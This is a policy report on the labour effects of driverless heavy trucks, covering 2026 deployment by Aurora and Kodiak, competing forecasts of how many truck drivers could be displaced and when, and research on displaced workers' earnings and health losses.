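# Who should bear the cost of driverless trucks: policy for displaced truck drivers and its distributional effects

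## What is a driverless truck replacing, and who drives now?

A driverless truck is a heavy truck that drives itself on approved routes with nobody on board. Engineers call this level 4 automation. The system does all the driving under the road, speed and weather conditions the developer has specified, and it must bring the truck to a safe stop without human help if something fails. Such trucks have carried paying freight on US public highways since May 2025, when the developer Aurora Innovation began commercial service.

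Drivers are a large part of the cost of moving freight by road. Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives a figure of about $1 a mile, taken from the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body. A carrier (a trucking company) that runs a truck without a driver saves that money, and a driver loses a livelihood. Technology firms, carriers, their customers and shoppers may all gain. The policy questions are whether any of them should make up the driver's loss and by what means, such as retraining, a temporary top-up for drivers whose new jobs pay less, cash support, help with moving or a slower rollout. The answers depend a good deal on which part of the job the truck takes over and who does that job now.

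### What the truck does and what people still do

Long-haul drivers move freight long distances by highway, often spending nights away from home in a bunk behind the seats. Besides highway driving, they inspect the truck, hook up the trailer, drive through city streets, wait at warehouses and refuel. Driverless trucks take over the highway miles, which account for most of what a long-haul driver is paid for. Those miles are easier for software than city streets because an interstate has no intersections, pedestrians or bicycles.

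*Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels"?*, an essay from about 2020 in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the usual plan for splitting a trip. A local driver collects a loaded trailer from a warehouse, factory or port and takes it to a transfer hub, a yard beside an interstate exit. Workers there supervise as a driverless truck couples to the trailer, and they handle the safety inspection and fueling. The truck then drives to a second hub near the destination, where another local driver picks up the trailer and delivers it. The plan uses three trucks, two drivers and up to three carriers for a load that used to need one of each, and it adds two handling stops, but both drivers work close to home.

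Aurora wants to skip the hubs where it can. Its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) advertises trucks that deliver straight to a customer's site, and lists a route from a customer's facility in Midland, Texas, to a sand mine in Monahans. Many of the replacement jobs for displaced drivers would come from the local legs at either end of a hub-to-hub trip, and each customer yard that a truck can reach by itself leaves one less of those legs for a person to drive.

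Under either arrangement, people still load and unload, inspect equipment and make most city deliveries. Gasoline tankers cover few miles in a day and need careful loading and unloading, so they will probably keep their drivers. When a truck with an empty cab meets an unusual situation, such as a broken-down vehicle half across a lane with flares and emergency crews around it, remote staff or a crew sent to the roadside must help. It is hard to tell how many jobs this work will support. Kodiak AI, a rival developer, operates driverless trucks in Texas with no required remote monitor, according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*.

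In another design for self-driving trucks, which the *Issues* essay calls autopilot, a person stays on board, lets the truck drive itself on the highway, and takes over for streets, docks and emergencies. Large carriers preferred this design when the essay appeared. The essay forecast that autopilot would win on cost unless governments intervened, because it needs no hubs. So far that forecast looks wrong for the leading American developers, who are selling trucks that drive with no one in the cab.

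Part of the appeal of a driverless truck is that legal limits on drivers' hours don't apply to it. Federal rules allow 11 hours of driving and 14 hours on duty in a day, require a 10-hour break, and cap duty time at 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in February 2026 that Aurora had validated a 1,000-mile driverless run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which would take nearly 17 hours at an average of 60 miles an hour. A person driving alone would have to stop for ten hours on the way, so the trip would take about 27 hours. Some carriers already avoid that stop by having two drivers take turns, known as team driving, and on those runs a driverless truck replaces two people.

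### Where deployment stands in December 2026

Driverless fleets are still tiny. Aurora had 25 trucks operating in late July, according to its chief executive, Chris Urmson, in Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Before that, many of Aurora's "driverless" miles had a person in the cab. A couple of weeks after the May 2025 launch, Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back. Aurora responded by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and having a contractor, Roush, fit them out. These trucks need no observer, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). They went into service between Dallas and Houston in July. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora's whole network then had ten driverless routes across the Sun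 Belt.

Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and Aurora (2026) reported in July that customers had already taken up all of that capacity. Urmson expected 20 to 25 of the International trucks by the end of September, which left about 175 to add in three months. Roush was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. At that rate it would build about 250 trucks in three full months, which is more than enough, but about 167 in two, which is slightly too few.

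Aurora sells its service in two ways. Under the first, which is most of its business now, Aurora holds the operating authority, controls the truck, carries the insurance and charges for the whole haul. Under the second, "Driver as a Service", the carrier buys and manages its own trucks and pays a subscription for the self-driving system. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) lists the company's price targets as more than $2 a mile for the full service and more than $0.85 a mile for the subscription. Aurora plans to start moving customers to the subscription in 2027.

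If a driver costs $1 a mile, that subscription saves the carrier at most 15 cents a mile on labour. The rest of the carrier's gain has to come from running the truck more, and Aurora expects very heavy use. It expects the 200 trucks to bring in revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 a truck. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year, or nearly 550 miles a day. A driver working alone could not legally match that. Even one who took no time off and spent all 60 permitted weekly duty hours driving at 60 miles an hour would cover only about 187,000 miles a year.

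The largest prospective order is from the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines, which plans to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028. The plan is based on a memorandum of understanding signed in April 2026, and Aurora warns investors that customers' intentions may not turn into binding orders. Kodiak has a smaller but binding agreement to equip 75 trucks for a per-mile fee, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026), though the announcement gave no delivery schedule. The customer, DTL Transport, is a Californian carrier that specialises in cross-country team runs.

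Kodiak's driverless trucks work mostly on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oilfield of west Texas and New Mexico. It had 35 trucks there with empty cabs at the end of June, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and 37 at the end of September, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). On public highways, its trucks still carry a safety driver when hauling freight for customers, including the large carriers J.B. Hunt and Werner. The first highway run without one, carrying IKEA freight between Dallas and Houston, is due before the end of the year. Kodiak will not start until it has finished its safety case, the documented argument that the system can operate safely under set conditions. By Kodiak's own measure, the case was 99% complete on October 30. *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the launch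 as approaching on December 1. The business is small for now, with third-quarter revenue of $3 million, according to *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026).

Truck makers are moving toward driverless trucks at different speeds. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo's autonomous unit and its partners had launched a freight service in Texas. The unit plans to start running trucks with no one on board in the first quarter of 2027, using Aurora's system. Paccar's chief executive said in July that the company had no plans yet to remove drivers.

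Add Aurora's year-end target, Hirschbach's 500, DTL's 75 and Kodiak's oilfield trucks, and the total is a little over 800.

### Who drives now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million jobs for heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers in 2024, with median pay of roughly $57,000 a year. The pay figure excludes the self-employed. In federal surveys, the typical driver is in their mid-forties, a few years older than the typical American worker. Aurora lists the ageing workforce among the reasons to buy its self-driving system.

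Most of these drivers do not do the work that driverless trucks are built for. Many deliver within one region and sleep at home, or haul specialised loads such as fuel. Driverless trucks best suit what the industry calls truckload carriage, where one customer fills the whole trailer and the driver takes it directly from origin to destination, typically 400 to 500 miles. Issues in Science and Technology put the number of truckload drivers at about 200,000 around 2020, roughly a tenth of all heavy-truck drivers. That estimate is old and leaves out some long-distance drivers.

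Less-than-truckload carriers combine many customers' shipments at terminals and run trailers between the terminals. Parcel companies do much the same between sorting centres. Highway drivers at both follow fixed routes between company yards, which is close to the transfer hub model, and the hubs are already built and paid for. These jobs tend to be better than truckload jobs, so drivers who lose them stand to lose more than truckload drivers do.

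Before Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, most of what is now truckload freight went through terminals, and the Teamsters union negotiated a single contract with all the large employers. The average trucker in the 1970s made the equivalent of more than $100,000 a year, by the essay's estimate. Drivers at the companies most likely to automate made about half that when the essay came out. Carriers pay them mainly by the mile or by the load, so they usually earn nothing for the hours they spend waiting at a dock. Many work 90 hours a week or more. At 90 hours a week for 50 weeks, $50,000 a year comes to about $11 an hour.

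How a driver is employed will matter later in this report as much as what the driver hauls. An employee, or company driver, operates the carrier's truck, and the carrier contributes to Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. A union member is an employee whose pay and protections come from a collective contract. The Teamsters still bargain for drivers at UPS and some less-than-truckload carriers but have little presence in truckload. The union is suing California over the state's new rules for heavy driverless trucks (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

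An owner-operator is self-employed and owns or leases the truck. Even so, many owner-operators haul for one large carrier that tracks and directs them by satellite much as it does its employees. They pay for the truck themselves, the carrier makes none of those insurance contributions for them, and they have no right to join a union. In a bad week, their expenses can exceed their revenue. When there is less freight, they are not laid off, but they get fewer loads and still owe the same truck payment.

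### Displacement, attrition and incidence

Displacement means losing a job or livelihood because the work is gone, not through choice or fault. A driver is displaced if her carrier moves the Dallas–Houston loads she hauls to driverless trucks and lays her off, but not if she quits because she is tired of sleeping in a truck.

Attrition is the fall in a workforce when an employer does not replace people who retire or leave. Suppose a carrier has 100 long-haul drivers and ten leave in a year. Instead of hiring replacements, it buys enough driverless capacity to cover their loads. Employment falls by a tenth without any layoffs, and the loss falls on the people who would have taken those ten jobs. They are much harder to find and compensate than laid-off drivers.

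Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up bearing a cost or keeping a gain after prices and wages adjust. If a carrier replaces a driver who costs $1 a mile with an Aurora subscription at 85 cents, it saves 15 cents a mile at first. When rivals do the same and undercut it, the rate it can charge falls by, say, 10 cents. Customers then get 10 cents of the saving and the carrier keeps 5. Aurora gets the other 85 cents of the dollar that used to go to the driver.

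## How many drivers could lose their jobs, and how fast?

Published forecasts vary widely. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, estimated in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) that over two million drivers in the United States and Europe would lose their jobs by 2030 if driverless trucks spread quickly. A model sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and released in January 2021 projected at most 11,000 layoffs in any one year, according to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*. Most of the difference comes from which drivers the researchers counted and how soon they assumed the trucks would arrive. Both studies predate commercial driverless service, which began in May 2025, and the short record since then is enough to rule out some scenarios.

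### Which drivers are in the count

The International Transport Forum compared the number of drivers that freight companies would need with the number of people willing to do the job. It estimated demand by multiplying the projected distance heavy trucks will cover by the drivers needed per million kilometres (8.1 in the United States, 17 in Europe), then subtracting the share of driving that driverless trucks would take over. It estimated supply by projecting how many men of each age would choose trucking. It counted only men because women make up less than 4% of American truck drivers and less than 2% of European ones. It treated any surplus of drivers over jobs as displacement.

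The study has four scenarios. In the baseline, driverless trucks never reach public roads, and in the conservative scenario they arrive slowly from 2030. "Regulated" adoption opens every long-distance route in 2028 and cities in 2030. "Disruptive" adoption opens half of long-distance routes in 2021, with cities following a year later. Under either of the two faster scenarios, between 3.4 and 4.4 million of the 6.4 million driving jobs expected in 2030 become redundant. The number of displaced drivers is smaller because some of those jobs would have gone unfilled anyway, and because the Forum assumed that 65% to 80% of potential recruits would anticipate driverless trucks and choose another career. The Forum had no data on how recruits respond, so those percentages are guesses.

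The totals include city drivers, so they are much larger than they would be for the driverless trucks now in service, which run on highways and some nearby industrial roads. The Forum also left out any extra freight that cheaper trucking would attract, which it acknowledged somewhat overstates the losses.

In *Driverless?* (2018), Viscelli, a sociologist who studies long-haul drivers, estimated that 294,000 jobs are in kinds of trucking with long stretches of highway, few other tasks and companies big enough to buy the technology. No dataset counts these drivers, so for most of these kinds of trucking he divided revenue by revenue per driver. The 86 largest carriers of ordinary dry trailers took in $30.5 billion from that freight, at about $174,000 a driver, which implies 175,000 drivers. The same method gives 36,000 drivers for refrigerated truckload and 127,000 for less-than-truckload carriers.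 Of the less-than-truckload drivers, he included only the 40%, or 51,000, who he estimated drive between terminals. For parcel companies he counted tractors instead and got 32,000.

That figure is the number of jobs the technology could replace, with no estimate of when. It is probably too low in one respect, because it covers only drivers who work for large carriers, as employees or contractors. Smaller carriers and independent owner-operators haul the same freight, and they could lose loads to cheaper driverless trucks even if they never buy one.

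Using a different method, Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, reached a similar figure. They estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs could be lost. They argued that forecasts of two or three million lost jobs counted people who do not drive heavy trucks, ignored the tasks drivers do besides driving, and treated local work as if it were highway work.

The later version of the federal model, in Taylor and Waschik's *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (2022), counts more long-haul drivers than Gittleman and Monaco do. It uses the shares they drew from a 2002 survey of truck use and defines long-haul as any tractor-trailer that operates more than 200 miles from its base. By that definition, 52% of drivers at trucking companies and 8% of drivers at firms that move their own goods are long-haul, a total of 539,000. The cutoff includes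 some drivers who sleep at home. The total is also based on a federal payroll survey that excludes the self-employed, so the layoff forecast leaves out most owner-operators.

The number of these jobs exposed at any given time depends on where the trucks can run. In the University of Michigan study *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, Mohan and Vaishnav (2022) used a federal shipment survey to compare the hours people now work on long trips with the hours they would work if driverless trucks ran between transfer hubs. Up to 94% of long-haul hours would be affected if the trucks could run across the country in all weather, compared with 10% if they were confined to the southern states where most developers were testing. Aurora's routes are still in the Sun Belt, so 10% is the better guide for now.

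### When layoffs begin

Taylor and Waschik project few layoffs mainly because they assume carriers adopt driverless trucks gradually. A long-haul tractor lasts about nine years, so each carrier that decides to automate converts a ninth of its fleet a year. On their fast path, about 95% of carriers have started automating after ten years, compared with 60% on the medium path and 30% on the slow one. They cap automation at 80% of long-haul driving because hazardous goods, valuable loads and border crossings may still need a person. If adoption starts in 2021, 48% of the long-haul fleet is driverless by 2030 on the fast path, and the share reaches the 80% cap by 2040.

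They then work out how many drivers carriers would have to hire each year:

hiring = change in the number of jobs + drivers who left

They assume that the number of drivers who leave each year equals 10.5% of the previous year's workforce. Carriers therefore keep recruiting if employment falls by less than that in a year, and lay drivers off only if it falls by more. Layoffs never occur on the slow and medium paths. On the fast path they occur for five years starting in 2032, and peak at almost 10,000 a year in 2033 and 2034.

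A simpler example shows how much attrition reduces layoffs. Suppose there are 400,000 long-haul drivers and 10.5% of them, or 42,000, leave the occupation each year. If driverless trucks remove 5% of the jobs (20,000), carriers still have to hire 22,000 people. If the trucks remove 15% (60,000), departures cover only 42,000 of the cuts and carriers lay off 18,000 drivers. If another 60,000 jobs go the next year, only 35,700 of the remaining 340,000 drivers leave on their own, and layoffs rise to 24,300.

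Automation can eliminate many driving jobs while causing few layoffs. In the federal model, carriers would hire about 110,000 long-haul drivers a year by 2050 without automation, but only about 20,000 with it. The layoff figure excludes the roughly 90,000 people a year who would otherwise have become long-haul drivers and would need to find other work. The layoff figure also depends on freight growth, with the long-haul fleet rising from 582,000 trucks in 2018 to just over a million in 2050. If freight grew more slowly, the same number of driverless trucks would cause more layoffs.

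### Do the people who leave hold the jobs that disappear?

Shortly before the federal study came out, Meera Joshi, then acting head of the federal truck-safety agency, warned of "extremely real and broad impacts" on the workforce. Finch Fulton, a former Transportation Department official who had joined an automated-truck start-up, told FreightWaves that today's truckers would probably be able to retire as truckers. That holds only if drivers leave their jobs in the same places and at the same companies where jobs are cut.

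Viscelli cites 2017 industry figures that put annual turnover at 95% at large truckload carriers and 7% at less-than-truckload carriers. Truckload carriers can therefore shrink quickly by hiring fewer drivers, but less-than-truckload carriers would shrink much more slowly that way. With 7% turnover, about 3,600 of the 51,000 terminal-to-terminal drivers in the less-than-truckload segment leave each year. Cutting 15% of those jobs in one year would remove 7,650, so roughly 4,100 drivers would have to move to local routes or lose their jobs.

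Even the 95% turnover figure overstates how much carriers could shrink their workforce without layoffs, because many of the drivers who leave go to another carrier. If all the large carriers stop hiring at once, drivers can't move from one to another, and more will stay where they are.

New drivers also do much of the quitting. Viscelli's report includes data on more than 5,000 hires at one large truckload firm, where half had left within about 27 weeks. Among drivers returning to the firm, it took more than five years for half to leave. The leaving rate should therefore fall once carriers hire fewer new drivers, but Taylor and Waschik hold it at 10.5% for three decades. They describe the leavers as retiring, but most can't be, since a steady 10.5% rate implies an average career of less than ten years. The rate comes from a 2018 report by Groshen and colleagues, who took it from the Bureau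 of Labor Statistics' projections of turnover by occupation.

Suppose that 25,000 of the 42,000 annual leavers in the earlier example are recent recruits. Once hiring stops, those departures stop too, and only 17,000 people leave each year. Cutting 20,000 jobs a year, which seemed possible without layoffs, would then require 3,000 layoffs a year.

Geography causes a similar problem. Suppose all 20,000 job cuts in the 5% case fall on a tenth of the 400,000 drivers, to match the share of hours that Mohan and Vaishnav found exposed in the southern states. About 4,200 of those 40,000 drivers leave in a year, so the cuts would put another 15,800 out of work or have them driving somewhere else, even though the national calculation shows no layoffs. Large truckload carriers send drivers all over the country and could reassign many of them, but a driver who shuttles between two terminals in Texas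 has fewer options.

Taylor and Waschik reply that anyone laid off can switch to short-haul driving, where about 138,000 people leave each year. That is many times the 10,000 layoffs they estimate for the worst year, so most displaced drivers could probably find work this way. But each vacancy they fill leaves one fewer for other job seekers. Mohan and Vaishnav, who also interviewed drivers and others in the industry, thought that growth in short-haul work was unlikely to make up for the lost long-haul hours. Viscelli is more optimistic about the number of jobs. He projects at least 100,000 at transfer hubs and, with online shopping included, possibly more new driving jobs than lost ones, though he expects many of the new jobs to be worse.

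### What a driver shortage changes

Job cuts hurt fewer people when many driving jobs are already unfilled. In the International Transport Forum's baseline, the United States and Europe would need about 6.4 million drivers in 2030, but fewer than 5.6 million people would be willing to work on current terms. The gap is clearest in Europe, where the large post-war generation is retiring and the supply of drivers would fall from 3.2 million to 2.8 million by 2040. Under the conservative scenario, Europe would still be short of drivers after driverless trucks arrive.

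If one in ten of the 400,000 long-haul jobs in the earlier example is vacant, driverless trucks could remove 60,000 jobs without any layoffs, because 40,000 posts are already empty and 37,800 drivers leave. If carriers hire no one and another 60,000 jobs go the next year, the vacancies run out and about 8,400 drivers are laid off. That is still only about a third of the second-year layoffs in the example without vacancies.

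The same problem is worse in Japan. In April 2024 the government capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year, which reduced how much each driver could legally work. It had warned in 2023 that, without countermeasures, the country could lack about 34% of the trucking capacity it needed in fiscal 2030. If the gap is close to that size, carriers could add driverless trucks for years before a working driver lost a job to one.

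In the United States, people have argued for years over whether there is a shortage of truck drivers. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, put the shortage at about 80,000 drivers in 2021 and warned that it could reach 160,000 by 2030. The workforce is ageing, which lends the carriers' claim some support. According to the International Transport Forum, the share of working American men aged 25 to 34 who drove heavy trucks fell from 1.5% to just under 1% in the decade to 2015. But the Forum found only "some evidence" of an emerging American shortage, and the result depended on its assumptions.

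Critics reply that carriers recruit plenty of drivers but fail to keep them. Viscelli estimates that tens of thousands of people a year, perhaps more than 100,000 in some years, train for truckload driving and quit the occupation within a year. He also points out that several million people trained to drive tractor-trailers have left the industry. Less-than-truckload carriers and companies with their own fleets, which pay better, have turnover of only 7% or 8%. Burks and Monaco (2019), in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?*, found no sign that the supply of drivers responds unusually to pay. On this view, carriers lack people willing to do a hard job at the wage they offer.

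The critics have the better case, at least for truckload. The cause of the shortage matters less for layoffs than for pay, because a carrier that is always recruiting can cut its workforce by recruiting less, whatever the reason for its vacancies. If there are too few people to do the work, driverless trucks haul freight that would otherwise lack a driver and take little from anyone. If carriers are short of drivers because they pay too little, the shortage is the drivers' best hope of a raise, and driverless trucks weaken that hope.

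### The forecasts against the trucks on the road

Under the International Transport Forum's disruptive scenario, half of long-distance routes would have opened to driverless trucks five years ago. But in late 2025, Aurora had five driverless trucks regularly hauling customers' freight, according to Trucking Dive. The regulated scenario has not yet reached its start date, but displacing two million drivers by 2030 would take hundreds of thousands of driverless trucks within about four years. Existing factories and orders will not provide that many.

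Viscelli's timeline has been more accurate. In September 2018, he described the fastest rollout he considered realistic. A few fleets would begin hub-to-hub service on Interstate 10 in the Southwest between about 2021 and 2025, several thousand trucks would be running by about 2028, and driverless service would largely replace long-haul truckload drivers between 2033 and 2043. Commercial service did start in the Southwest, near the end of the period he gave. The targets and orders announced so far total a little over 800 trucks, so developers will need many more customers to reach several thousand by 2028.

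Taylor and Waschik used 2021 as the starting year, though they knew the technology was not ready. Starting in 2025 instead moves the first layoffs on the fast path from 2032 to 2036. But the fast path also has about 169,000 driverless trucks on the road six years after the start. If Aurora meets its target, there will be about 240 at the end of 2026, more than a year and a half into commercial service.

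Production is one of the main limits on how fast drivers could lose their jobs. Aurora's contractor, Roush, plans to build 1,000 trucks a year, while by Taylor and Waschik's figures, carriers replace about 65,000 long-haul tractors a year.

But each driverless truck should do more work than the truck it replaces. A tractor that lasts a million miles over nine years covers about 111,000 miles a year. Aurora's revenue target implies about 200,000 miles a year, so one of its trucks would do the work of about 1.8 drivers. A thousand trucks would replace 1,800 drivers, or about 4% of the 42,000 who leave each year anyway. It would take about 23,000 new driverless trucks a year to replace as many drivers as leave.

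Aurora's supplier Aumovio is due to start making a third generation of the hardware in the second half of 2027, and Aurora and Paccar are working out how to install it on Paccar's assembly lines, according to Transport Topics. If Aurora meets its year-end target, its driverless fleet will have grown from five trucks to about 200 in little more than a year. It can't keep growing that fast, but even much slower growth would change the date of the first layoffs considerably. The table below starts from 200 trucks at the end of 2026 and assumes 400,000 drivers, a constant 10.5% leaving rate, no growth in freight and 1.8 drivers replaced per truck.

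| Growth of the driverless fleet | Trucks at the end of 2030 | First year in which job cuts exceed departures |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3,200 | 2034 |
| Triples every year | 16,200 | 2031 |
| Quadruples every year | 51,200 | 2030 |

Layoffs could come sooner than this for drivers on particular routes or at carriers with low turnover. Carriers may also not wait nine years for their old trucks to wear out. The International Transport Forum noted that the savings might justify replacing some trucks early, and a customer who buys a complete haul from Aurora has no truck to replace. But some of the driverless trucks' freight will come from railways rather than from truck drivers. Rail output falls by about 10% by 2050 on Taylor and Waschik's fast path. Large national layoffs look unlikely before 2030 but are quite possible in the early 2030s, if factories can build tens of thousands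 of driverless trucks a year and carriers want them.

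## What does a displaced driver lose, and who loses most?

If carriers lay off large numbers of drivers in the 2030s, most of them will find other work. Past mass layoffs suggest that they will earn less for ten years or more, and that some will die earlier than they otherwise would have. But the best evidence comes from people who had held one job for years, and many truck drivers have not.

### Lost earnings

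Economists measure the cost of a layoff by comparing displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) did this with quarterly pay records for 5% of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986. It followed people who had worked for one firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986. The records don't show why anyone left, so the study focused on firms that had shrunk by more than 30% from their late-1970s peak, where most departures were probably layoffs.

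Six years later, these workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay. Their earnings had begun to fall three years before they left and recovered little beyond the third year after. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years. Even people who lost a job outside manufacturing and found another in the same narrow industry still earned 18% less. Workers from transport, communications and utilities lost $9,060 a year in 1987 dollars, about 50% more than the average. That group includes telephone and power company staff, so the figure is only a rough guide to truckers' losses. The study also excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without wages, so it misses the people who fared worst.

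Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost the job when the firm cut its workforce by at least 30%. They added up the losses over 20 years, giving less weight to later ones:

total loss = sum, for years 1 to 20, of (earnings lost in year *s*) ÷ 1.05^(*s* − 1)

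Men displaced when national unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those displaced when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. For a driver on the median wage of about $57,000, those losses would be roughly $80,000 and $160,000. Displacement during a recession cut first-year earnings by 39%, compared with 25% during an expansion, and the gap between the two groups lasted for decades.

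Losses are typically smaller in Europe, though they vary by country. In Sweden, displaced workers earned 24% less than comparable workers after one year and 8% less after ten, according to *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023). About 13% of the displaced workers had no earnings a year after the layoff, versus 3% of the comparison group.

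### Harm to health

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania pay records to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after displacement were 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later they were still 10% to 15% higher. If that excess lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose between 1 and 1.5 years of life. The paper found little effect on men displaced close to retirement.

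Deaths rose most among the men who lost the most pay. Lower average earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run increase, though the study doesn't prove that the lost pay caused the deaths. Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, so the figures may overstate the usual effect. In Europe, one study found extra deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, but another found none in Finland.

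Leaving long-haul driving could improve some drivers' health, since the job involves very long hours, broken sleep and weeks away from home. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on job loss and AI, suggests that people's day-to-day mood may not worsen if they swap unpleasant work for leisure. It predicts more harm to their mental health and life satisfaction, especially if they stay out of work for long.

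### Do these losses carry over to truck drivers?

According to 2012 industry figures cited by Viscelli, drivers had been with their current employer for an average of 2.8 years at truckload carriers and 7.9 years at less-than-truckload carriers. Many truckload drivers would therefore fall outside Davis and von Wachter's sample, while the typical less-than-truckload driver would meet even the Pennsylvania study's stricter six-year tenure requirement.

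Workers with shorter service usually lose less, but the loss is still substantial. Rose and Shem-Tov (2023), in *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, studied full-time workers earning $15 an hour or less, a group that changes jobs often. Six years after a layoff, these workers earned 13% less than they otherwise would have, and their losses had added up to more than $40,000. According to UCLA Anderson Review, those who had earned $15 to $30 an hour earned 17% less, mostly because their new jobs paid less per hour. Truck drivers could fall into either group, because a $57,000 salary works out at about $27 an hour for a 40-hour week but under $13 for a 90-hour week.

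These studies may understate drivers' losses from automation, because they mostly follow workers whose own employer shrank while similar firms kept hiring, and automation may lead large trucking companies to all cut back at once. Davis and von Wachter also note that losses tend to rise with time in an occupation as well as time in a job. Long-haul drivers surveyed at truck stops in 2010 averaged more than 16 years in the occupation, across all their employers.

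How much this matters depends on why displaced workers earn less. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that the loss of a better-paying employer explained only 17% of the long-term losses in Washington State after the 2008 recession. If it explained most of them, a truckload driver who changes carriers every few years would have little to lose. For truckload drivers, the 13% to 17% that Rose and Shem-Tov found is probably the best starting point, and it could be too low if long-haul work disappears across the industry. The larger losses in the older studies are a better guide for less-than-truckload and parcel drivers.

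### An estimate for driving jobs

*Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Groshen, Helper and colleagues, 2018) applied this research to self-driving vehicles. Securing America's Future Energy, a nonprofit that wants to reduce American dependence on oil, paid for the work and supplied four scenarios: fast or slow adoption of driverless trucks, and self-driving cars owned by households or by fleets.

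For each scenario, the researchers asked industry experts what share of each occupation's jobs would disappear. The occupations include bus and taxi drivers, mechanics and some police patrol officers. Combining one truck scenario with one car scenario gives an estimate of 1.4 to 2.6 million jobs lost over about 30 years. Between 919,000 and 996,000 of these are heavy-truck driving jobs, more than three times Viscelli's count of the jobs at risk.

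The researchers then assumed that 10.5% of the truck drivers whose jobs disappear would have left the occupation that year anyway, so cutting 10,000 jobs means 8,950 layoffs. With similar adjustments for the other occupations, the total falls to between 1.3 and 2.3 million displaced workers. In the earlier example of 20,000 job cuts among 400,000 drivers, this method gives 17,900 layoffs, while the federal model gives none. Groshen and colleagues argue that a vacancy at a distant company doesn't keep a driver from being displaced. That is reasonable for drivers tied to one terminal, but large truckload carriers lose so many drivers each year that the method probably exaggerates their layoffs.

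The researchers estimated what happens next from the Displaced Worker Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people about jobs they lost in the previous three years. Of every 100 displaced workers, about 48 have a job a year later, 39 are looking for one and 13 have stopped looking. Beyond the third year, the researchers assume that unemployment among these workers returns to the national average by the sixth year, and that the number who have dropped out of the workforce returns to normal over about 16 years. Even at the peak in the 2040s, the layoffs add only 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

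The survey tends to understate lost earnings because it has no comparison group, so the researchers used Davis and von Wachter's estimates instead. They multiplied average full-time pay in each occupation by the number of years' earnings lost by displaced workers of the same sex and, for men, similar age. The average loss is just over $80,000 per worker, or about $120,000 in a recession. *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?* (Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues, 2019), a later summary, gives these figures as a range and puts the total at $100 billion to $200 billion.

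The average probably overstates the losses of truckload drivers with short service, because it is based on people with at least three years in the job. It may well understate the losses of less-than-truckload drivers in their late forties.

### Which drivers have most to lose

Older drivers have less time to recover. In Davis and von Wachter's figures, men displaced in their thirties lost 1.2 years of pay over the next 20 years, while men displaced in their fifties lost 1.8 years of pay in only ten years, or 24% of what they would have earned. In the 1993 published version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues found that age made little difference, but 90% of the people who left their jobs in that study were between 26 and 48.

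Almost half of the long-haul drivers in the 2010 survey were 50 or older, and most of them will have retired by the mid-2030s. The people most exposed to layoffs at that point are now in their late thirties and forties. They will be old enough to find it hard to start a new career, but still too young to retire.

Few drivers have a bachelor's degree to help them find other work. According to the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017), 93% of people in driving jobs, including bus, taxi and delivery drivers, lacked one in census data for 2010 to 2014. In the same data, 4.2% of Black workers, 3.3% of Hispanic workers and 3.1% of Native American workers drove for a living, compared with 2.7% of white workers. The typical Hispanic driver earned about $5,800 a year more than the typical Hispanic worker in other jobs. The difference was almost $2,500 for Black workers and about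 $2,000 for Native Americans. Drivers' long hours probably explain some of these pay differences.

In the 2010 survey of long-haul drivers with at least a year's experience, 74% were white and 94% were men. Viscelli reports evidence that new recruits are more likely to be immigrants or people of colour. If carriers cut jobs by hiring fewer people, these groups will therefore bear more of the loss than a count of laid-off drivers would suggest.

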